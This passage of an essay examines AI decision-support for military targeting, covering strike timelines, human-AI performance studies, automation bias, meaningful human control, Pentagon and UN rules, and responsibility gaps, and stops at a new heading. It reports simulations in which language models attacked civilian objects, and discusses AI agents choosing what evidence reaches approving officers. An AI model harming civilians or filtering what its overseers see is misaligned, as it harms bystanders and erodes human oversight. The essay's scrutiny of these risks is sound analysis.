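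Speed matters for planned air strikes too. The American process takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall how much the delay frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to move a few dozen known targets up the list but had to wait three or four days. Changing one mission affects aircraft, crews and refuelling across the whole plan. Software can work through those changes in minutes, while the officer still chooses the targets.

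The argument that such software could protect civilians starts with mistakes that large staffs made without it. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A system that compares every target with the latest imagery and no-strike list might prevent some such errors. It might also have caught the outdated intelligence behind the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, although the campaign's planners already had Maven.

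The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". In the same report, which the NZ Herald republished, a critic replied that the IDF had apparently accepted more civilian deaths per strike than before, and that more people had died because AI let it strike faster. Both claims could be true, because more strikes can kill more people even if the error rate falls. To settle the matter, the IDF would have to publish error rates with and without the software, at the same threshold and for similar targets.

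### A person with AI, and AI alone

Supporters often conflate two claims. The first is that a person decides better with AI than without it. The second is that the person and the AI together decide better than the AI alone. The capacity premise depends on the first claim, but if the second is false, the case for better decisions becomes a case for removing the person.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested both claims in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as an effect size, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

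People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as an officer does when he approves or rejects a target.

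Two tasks from their review illustrate the pattern. The third row of the table comes from a later trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), who gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use the language model GPT-4.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
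| Diagnosing written medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The people looking at birds were good enough to notice many of the AI's mistakes. Those reading hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so when they overruled the AI, they were often wrong. The doctors gained almost nothing from excellent advice from the AI.

All of these systems are now old. Better models should strengthen the first claim, since people who follow better advice make better decisions. They may weaken the second, because as the AI improves, a person has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to overrule a correct answer. A person can still help by knowing something the AI does not, for example that a building's owner has just phoned to say families are sheltering inside.

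None of these experiments involved choosing military targets, where the comparison with AI alone is harder to make because there is no agreed correct answer, as there is when naming a bird, to how many civilian deaths would justify destroying a particular missile launcher. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) avoided part of this problem by counting choices that the law of war clearly forbids. Three language models acted as countries in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects at least some of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

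Drinkall used these models without adapting them for military work, and companies have since replaced them with much better ones. His results are therefore weak evidence about what Maven would do on its own. The fourfold difference between the models is more useful, because it suggests that an army that changes its supplier may also change the advice its officers receive about civilians.

### Who follows bad advice

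A person advised by an AI may accept bad advice, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The Navy's inquiry does not support this, since Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another.

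In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues studied automation bias in two experiments with 558 people, some in a laboratory with a robot and the rest online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do. Each participant then played the operator of an armed drone. Pictures of targets flashed past, each with a symbol that marked it as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it was. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

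The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, people changed their answers 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave a different task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for ten or seven seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then keep their answer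 or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 per cent), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). Both trial totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public followed its advice an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

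Algorithm aversion was almost the same in the two groups, at 45.1 per cent of trials for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. But their measure of aversion is doubtful. They counted 229 trials in which cadets rejected correct advice. The AI was right about half the time, so it gave correct advice in only about 258 of the 516 trials, and cadets would have rejected nearly nine-tenths of that advice. These cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so in many of the 229 trials they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only disagreements, but that is hard to reconcile with their counts.

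The finding on automation bias is firmer, though its cause is uncertain. The researchers think that military training and education about AI may explain it, but admit that they cannot prove this. But the cadets also took the test three years later than the public and were much better at the task. In practice the public scored 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

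The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, although the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Kahn and colleagues present this as well-judged trust, and it is ordinarily sensible to trust a tested system more. But officers who do so can still go wrong if a supplier or a superior overstates how well the system did in its tests.

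The two studies appear to disagree about how easily people defer to a machine. The most likely explanation is that the cadets could check the advice and Holbrook's participants could not. The Australian cadets who ignored labels on video clips could see for themselves whether the man held a rifle or a camera. An officer at a headquarters is often closer to Holbrook's participants, because he cannot see who is in the building and depends on information the software has gathered. Showing him the evidence behind each label would help, especially if some of it comes from a source the software did not use.

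### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Experiments like these can show which conditions make people trust a machine too much, but not how often a real staff would approve a wrong target. A headquarters has lawyers, several layers of review and sometimes hours to decide, which should reduce errors. Tired staff, superiors who want results and an enemy who is trying to deceive them could increase errors.

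A bigger problem is that the artificial advice in both studies was right only about half the time, so people who ignored it lost nothing on average. Armies would not keep a system that inaccurate. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen Maven get 200 targets right may check the next one less carefully than a cadet using an unfamiliar system would. The laboratory figures may therefore understate the danger from accurate software.

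They also leave out errors caused by an organisation's rules. If a commander orders his staff to accept every recommendation above a certain score, an officer who follows a bad one is obeying an instruction and shows no bias. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image-recognition programs can be wrong even when their reported confidence is high, so the software's confidence score is a poor basis for such a rule.

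An army could learn much more from its own exercises by planting known errors in a target list, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and counting how many the staff catch. Comparing staff using the software, staff working without it and the software alone would test both performance claims under realistic pressure. The planted errors should be rare, as they would be in a good system, because people who expect an error in every list will check more carefully than they would in a war.

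### Losing judgment and training it

Even if AI improves decisions today, officers who rely on it may become worse at making decisions themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she argues that moral judgment is a skill people acquire by practice, much as craftsmen learn a trade. A soldier learns restraint by facing situations that call for it and living with the results. If machines handle those situations, the next generation of soldiers may know the rules but not recognise when they apply.

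Her argument fits target selection well. A young analyst who builds a case against a suspect by hand has to notice gaps in the evidence and consider innocent explanations. If he only approves cases that software has put together, he gets less practice at both. Years later, he may be the senior officer who is supposed to correct the software's mistakes.

Direct evidence that military officers lose moral skill in this way is hard to find. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who hand more of their thinking to AI tools score lower on critical thinking, but weaker thinkers may use the tools more. A medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) gives a better indication. It looked at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients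 before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and spotting a growth relies on perception rather than moral judgement. But the apparent decline took only months, and the doctors were experienced specialists.

But AI could also train judgment. Vallor accepted in a later paper that technology may increase moral skill as well as erode it. A simulator could take an officer through more difficult cases in a month than he would meet in a career, and show him afterwards what was in each building. A language model could generate objections to every strike he proposes. The Internet Governance Project recommends this sort of training, and the West Point results are at least consistent with the idea that education helps.

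This reply is convincing for judgments that an instructor can mark, such as whether an officer in a simulator mistook a school for a barracks. A simulator cannot so easily settle whether he was right to accept three civilian deaths to destroy a launcher, and if it scores him anyway, he may simply learn the designers' opinion. For questions like that, he still needs to argue with other people, including some who disagree with him.

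Officers will also lose the skills they learned in training if they never use them in their daily work. The West Point cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and a headquarters could use the same procedure for a sample of its targets. Officers would assess the raw evidence and record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. This would slow down part of the work, but it would keep officers in practice, and their commander would learn how often they and the software disagree.

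## What counts as human control over an AI-supported strike

Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. An officer could satisfy that promise by studying a file for an hour before he approves a strike, or by clicking "yes" after two seconds. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*, 2026). To test the control premise, we need to specify what the officer must know and be able to do.

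### Four degrees of control

Suppose software marks a building as an enemy command post and proposes a strike. An officer may have any of four kinds of control over what happens next.

1. Formal approval: nobody fires until he agrees.
2. Informed approval: he also knows what evidence supports the label, how often the software is wrong and who else may be in the building, and he has time to think about it.
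3. Power to refuse: he can say no without falling hopelessly behind or damaging his career, and the strike then does not happen.
4. Power to set the criteria: he decides what counts as a command post, how confident the software must be before it proposes one, and how many civilian deaths he would accept to destroy it.

A person can have a later kind of control without the earlier ones. A general may set the criteria without ever seeing a target, while a lieutenant approves every target under criteria he cannot change. Armies can reasonably divide the work like this, but the person with the power to refuse also needs the information to know when to use it.

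Military writers usually describe human control by the person's role in the machine's operation. A person is "in the loop" if they take a direct part in its decisions, "on the loop" if it attacks by itself but they can override it, and "off the loop" if they can do nothing after launching it. These terms don't describe how much the person understands, so an officer who gives only formal approval is "in the loop" just as much as one who has all four kinds of control.

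The legal scholar Rosa Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, calls merely authorising a strike a "nominal input". She distinguishes control, which includes the ability to intervene in time, from judgment, which means weighing whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part, so an officer has to know what the civilian is doing now. Villar accepts software that lays out information for people to assess, but she objects to software that turns it into a finished target profile, because she thinks the officer then loses the context that gave the information meaning. This is a real danger, but a profile that shows the evidence for and against it could still let the officer make the assessment she wants.

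### Eighty-six seconds

Informed approval of a strike takes time. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. The time per target depends heavily on the number of reviewers and how they divide the work.

| Arrangement | Time for each target |
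|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86 seconds |
| Twenty reviewers, each taking different targets | 29 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers in five teams of four | 7 minutes with the whole team |
| Twenty reviewers, then one commander who approves every target | 29 minutes, then 86 seconds |

Keeping twenty people on duty around the clock would take sixty people in eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could staff. But the commander in the last row would still have only 86 seconds, however many analysts prepared the files, unless the army let more commanders approve strikes.

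The true figure for Iran is unknown. Many of the 1,000 targets were probably fixed sites that staff had examined weeks or months before the war. If 900 of them needed no further work, a single reviewer would have had more than 14 minutes for each of the other 100. The number of people who saw each file is not public either. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical strike involving a targeting analyst, the authorising commander and a military lawyer. One approval might also cover several buildings on the same base.

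Early preparation gives reviewers more time, but the information can go out of date, as it reportedly had before the strike on the school in Minab. Even if a lawyer spent a whole day on a file in the autumn, somebody has to check before the attack that the building is still what the file describes. The 86 seconds or 29 minutes are best understood as the time available for that last check. Either is ample if the software shows what has changed since the last review, but a reviewer who has to find that out himself would need far longer.

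### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough time and power, to decide its effects. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013, when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over each attack but did not define it in detail.

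In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. If families moved into the command post overnight, tracking would require that this fact could stop the strike, and tracing would require that somebody involved understood what the software could and could not detect. The two philosophers concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law of war demands or adapt to everything that matters morally on a battlefield.

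Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that people control many machines that do not respond to moral reasons. His example is an office thermostat that has learned to cool the room whenever he wears a thick jumper. He wears one on a day when the cold will make a visiting colleague ill. The thermostat does not respond to this important moral reason, but Wood thinks he still controls it and has simply forgotten his duty to his colleague. Similarly, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though criminally badly. Wood adds that the law has never required weapons to respond to reasons, only the people who use them.

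He also argues that some versions of the standard are "bans in disguise". If a person must control each individual attack, armies would have to give up missile defences they have used for decades, and perhaps any weapon that scatters several warheads over an area. This objection is convincing, so campaigners who want a ban should argue for one openly.

Wood's thermostat example is less persuasive, because he applies the tracking condition to the machine alone, when it could also apply to the machine together with the people around it. An office worker who checks his diary before setting the temperature would then meet the condition, and so would a headquarters whose staff would notice the families and cancel the strike. If the man firing into the air has meaningful control of his gun, then meaningful control does very little to protect the people below. Wood seems to recognise this, because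 he later requires users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects.

Wood's test is whether a system extends its user's will or lets the user offload it, which is close to the distinction between extension and substitution. He concludes that a fully autonomous weapon can leave a person more in control than decision-support software does. Someone who launches such a weapon can't intervene later, so they have to think beforehand about the targets, the place, the time and the bystanders. An officer using decision-support software sees the software's recommendation first and may defer to it. Wood calls such software the typical case of offloading, though he accepts that design and training can prevent it.

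He is right that the order matters, but he compares a careful user of one technology with a careless user of the other. A hurried officer could launch an autonomous weapon with whatever settings the last unit left in it, and a careful officer could give his software a narrow task and check its sources.

### The rules in late 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Mitchell Institute, 2024). Trained operators must also be able to understand the weapon readily, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons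 nor requires a person to approve every attack.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves a gap, because it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. A drone that chooses its own targets has to meet the directive's standard, but a program that gives an officer a ranked list of the same targets does not, on the assumption that the officer supplies the judgment. The directive does require anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to act with care and obey the law of war. It therefore still applies to many officers who act on the software's advice, though it sets no standard for the advice itself.

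Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose four additions:

- The chain of command would name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets.
- Operators would carefully review each such target at every stage of the targeting cycle.
- The software would keep a record of its reasoning that people can read.
- Lawyers would review the software itself as a "means or method of warfare".

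The second would be the most demanding, since an army would need far more reviewers or would have to strike fewer targets a day. That is a good reason to expect resistance, but the extra reviewers or slower pace would also make the review more than a formality.

Other American writers also want to widen the debate. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many military tasks, not autonomy as such.

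The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap, because their definition excludes software that only recommends targets. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A draft of 18 December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. According to Wood, this phrase replaced "meaningful human control", probably because some states thought the older term had become too political. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* still used the older term.

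The draft is not law, and states have not agreed to turn it into a treaty. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its content and legal status remain open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the result to both American and Russian opposition.

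Cole and Wilkinson (2026) say in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain's new government has also stepped up its plans for military AI. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. These records matter for human control because without them the ministry cannot find out how often its officers approve the wrong target, or whether a new program helps them make fewer of these mistakes.

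### The case for deciding at the moment of attack

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases his argument on a wrong decision he made in August 2009, while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were hurt, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

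He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Even so, he wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use the context and the child's behaviour to work out which, but he thinks a computer only compares what it detects with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is much less to misidentify.

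The American colonel in Somalia who hesitated before three abandoned tanks is better evidence for this view than Ramos's own story. Nobody had written a rule about children playing in tanks, and the colonel did not need one. A person who is present can respond to situations that the people who wrote the rules did not expect. If he can also refuse, he has a last chance to prevent a mistake that everyone before him missed.

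Heller (2023) observes that critics of autonomous weapons tend to imagine an ideal soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. That criticism does not fairly apply to Ramos, who begins with his own error. But he then needs a reason to think that exhausted people will judge better than machines, and the firefight does not provide one. He argues that AI's limits in ground combat are structural and that more data will not remove them. This is a prediction about a technology that has improved very quickly, and his argument would be easier to defend without it.

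His argument also applies less well to an officer at a headquarters than to a soldier on a ridge. The colonel in Somalia could see the hatches open, but a headquarters officer usually cannot see who is in a building. Leaving the decision to him adds protection only if he has his own source of information, such as a live video feed or a telephone line to troops nearby.

### The case for deciding beforehand

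Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues nearly the opposite in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He thinks a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people then have little time and poor information and are under great stress.

He gives the example of intelligence that links a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers have to rely on clues such as the van's movements and timing. They can miss a real threat or attack a harmless van, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass through an area and ten carry explosives. A loose software setting flags 90 per cent of the dangerous vans and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while a strict setting flags 60 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

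| Setting | Dangerous vans caught | Dangerous vans missed | Harmless vans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 1 | about 50 |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | about 5 |

The strict setting lets three more bombs through and spares about 45 harmless vans. Santoro argues that legally and politically accountable people should choose the setting, through doctrine and rules of engagement. Gunners should not have to make that choice during an operation, and it should not vary from one gunner to the next. If an army avoids discussing these numbers, the software will still need a setting, and a programmer may end up choosing it.

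Critics reply that combat is too varied for rules made in advance. Santoro answers that if a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive data, a single tired person is unlikely to do better. Under his proposal, senior people would set the limits, and operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing each attack. He considers this compatible with Directive 3000.09, which does not specify when anyone must exercise judgment.

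Wood shows how detailed such limits can be. In his example, a weapon recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, release it only at night, when nobody is driving a bulldozer, set it to switch off after an hour, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Together, these limits would rule out most of the ways it could hit the wrong thing, even though nobody watches it fly. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires a person only in the policy loop.

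This is a good account of how to control a weapon that hunts tanks in an empty field. It is less adequate for targeting people or buildings in a city, where no simple limit on place and time will exclude civilians. The rules can also be wrong, as when the Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. An operator who watches only for patterns will not notice such a fault until it has caused several mistaken attacks. Santoro's argument against overriding individual decisions also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system. When the operator does know more, for example because a patrol has just reported a school bus behind the van, his refusal is useful, and good design would make it easy.

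### When agents decide what to look for

Both positions assume that people either make the decision or write the rules for it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that AI agents may leave them doing little of either. The agents she has in mind use a language model to plan their own steps, draw on tools such as databases and sensors, check the results and keep going until they reach a goal. She thinks four features make them attractive to armies:

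- Initiative: if the evidence is weak, the agent can send another drone to look. It also decides when to ask a human.
- Interpretation: a commander can say that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which, and the agent works out what would count as evidence.
- Pursuit of goals: told to maintain air superiority over an area, it sets itself smaller tasks and reorders them when a new aircraft appears on radar.
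- Memory: it may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush.

Each feature moves a choice from a person to the agent. Under Davidovic's modest minimum for human control, someone's judgment must help explain why the army struck this target and not another. The explanation usually lies in the commander's intentions and the data about possible targets. If an agent interprets the intentions and selects the data, the officer who approves the strike contributes little to either. In Licklider's terms, the officer has lost much of the initiative as well as the integration.

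Davidovic considers the reply that a person still makes the final decision, and compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect owns the right type of gun and that someone like him was near the murder scene, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's choice of what to pass on explains why it is wrongful. Another reply is that engineers exercise human judgment when they build and test the agent. Davidovic thinks this judgment is too remote, because the agent later changes its plans in ways that neither the engineers nor the commander intended. She also doubts that people could supervise the agent as it works, because it does so much so quickly that they would need another AI system to follow it. They would then be judging the second system's reports rather than the targets.

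Davidovic admits that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using language-model agents. Anduril sells a battle-management system called Lattice that combines data from thousands of sensors, but she found no public evidence that such agents run it. The Pentagon's intentions are clearer. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and it has offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let people direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language.

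Commanders have always depended on subordinates who choose what to tell them, as the captain of the Vincennes did, but those subordinates can explain their choices afterwards. When an AI agent makes the choices, there may be nobody to ask, and the reasoning it records is useful only if it matches what the agent did.

Davidovic's argument is strongest when the goal is broad. An agent told to maintain air superiority has to decide what threatens that superiority. If a commander instead asks it to find every launcher of a named type within 50 kilometres of his base, and an officer looks at the images, the commander's criterion explains most of the result. People who use agents therefore keep more of the power to set the criteria when they state those criteria more precisely.

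She thinks that a ban on such agents would be right in principle if the risks proved too great, but that states would not agree to one. She would rather they stopped treating human approval as the main safeguard where it has become a formality. She recommends more realistic testing, limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome, and some parts of the system that no language model interprets. For example, ordinary code could enforce a no-strike list, so that an agent's reasoning could not override a hospital's protection.

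### What the public accepts

In January 2026, before the war with Iran, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

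| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports a decision | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| A human stays in the loop | Recommending evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| AI acts alone | Disrupting enemy communications with drones | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

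In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses on average. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine did more, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself came last everywhere. Even so, most publics did not reject it. The researchers report that its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (They elsewhere give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

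People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to support its military uses, and people more willing to use military force were somewhat more likely to do so. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous weapon. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support.

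The survey found that the public accepts AI that finds targets for air strikes more readily than AI that attacks alone, which is some encouragement for defenders of decision-support software. But the survey used only one example for each combination of lethality and automation, so some of the differences may reflect the task. People may prefer evacuation routes to jamming, for example, for reasons unrelated to automation. The question about air strikes also didn't specify how many targets the AI would find or how carefully anyone would check them, so respondents may have pictured an officer studying each one.

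Villar suspects that armies benefit from this picture. She argues that a human reviewer makes targeting software look legitimate even when he cannot assess the targets properly. Researchers could test part of her claim by describing the same software to two groups, giving the reviewer 29 minutes for each target in one version and 86 seconds in the other. If support were the same in both groups, the public would be responding to the reviewer's presence rather than his ability to assess the targets.

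## Who answers for a strike that AI helped to plan

A human reviewer who makes targeting software look legitimate is also the obvious person to blame when a strike goes wrong. According to the responsibility premise, blaming the reviewer is fair, because AI is a tool and people answer for what they do with their tools. Filler defends this view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a Pentagon institute. He points out that algorithms, like rifles and cruise missiles, have no intentions, so the intent behind a strike always belongs to the people who authorise it. That is true, but it doesn't establish which of the many people who contribute to a strike must answer for what.

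### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose an officer approves a strike on what software has labelled a command post, and the building turns out to be a clinic. A person is causally responsible for the deaths if what he did or failed to do affected whether they happened. That includes the officer, the programmer, the analyst who entered the address and the sailor who loaded the missile.

A person is morally responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, only if he knew what he was doing, or was at fault for not knowing, and could have acted differently. Legal responsibility depends on rules, which can be stricter or looser than morality. A court usually needs proof of a guilty mind to convict someone of a war crime, but a state may owe compensation for a violation that none of its officials intended.

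If AI is a tool, it follows only that the officer who used it helped to cause the deaths. Whether he deserves blame depends on what the software showed him, how long he had and whether he could have refused.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, the doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits AI badly because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime. Software can't commit one, and an officer who honestly mistook the clinic for a command post probably hasn't either. The commander could still be liable for his own orders, for example if he told his staff to accept labels he knew were unreliable.

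Filler relies on a broader naval tradition. If a crew's negligence causes a collision while the captain is asleep, the navy relieves her of command because she should have built a crew that could sail safely without her. Armies could easily apply this rule to a commander whose staff misuse software. But the captain loses her post, not her liberty, and the navy can remove her without finding her guilty of a crime.

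### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm done through a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns while in use comes to follow rules that nobody wrote.
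3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot always predict or control what it does.
4. So for some of the harm it does, neither of them is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the paper on minotaurs, applied the problem to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody could be held responsible for these. The programmers could not foresee the aircraft's choice, and may have warned the army that it could choose wrongly. The commander did not make or control that choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon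 would be wrong. He compared it to sending children to fight, because child soldiers choose whom to shoot but are not fully responsible, and their commanders do not fully control them.

Neither argument applies directly to decision-support software. Most current models stop learning before release, although nobody can predict all their answers, and an officer still approves each strike. A responsibility gap arises only if that approval gives him no more control over the choice than Sparrow's commander had. An officer who has about a minute for each target and cannot see the evidence is close to that position.

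Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that commanders and developers can share responsibility. Filler divides it by role, so that developers answer for foreseeable flaws, operators for how they use the system, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. This is a good way to find people at fault, but there may not be any. If ten people each make a small, excusable mistake, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the result.

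Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of his post. An army would then always have someone to hold accountable. The arrangement is fair if the officer can refuse to use a system he distrusts, but otherwise he is little more than a paid scapegoat. States can also impose liability without proof of fault, as many do for nuclear accidents.

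Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's demand that somebody must be responsible for every death. Engineers accept that even a well-made bridge has some chance of failing. A regulator can likewise set a tolerable failure rate for a weapon, and the makers are at fault if the weapon fails more often. If it fails within the limit, there may be nobody to blame. People treat many other dangerous machines this way, but the approach leaves the hard question to whoever sets the limit. The people who bear the risk from a weapon also have not usually agreed to it.

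Armies already depend on people whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Filler notes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can at least record which information it used and which options it rejected. However, a court can question and punish a soldier but not software.

Filler's best reply to Matthias is that a commander who knows he cannot predict what a system will do in a crowded city is to blame for sending it there, because he controls that decision. This closes the responsibility gap wherever the uncertainty is known. It works less well when a system has passed every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody expected.

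### The moral crumple zone

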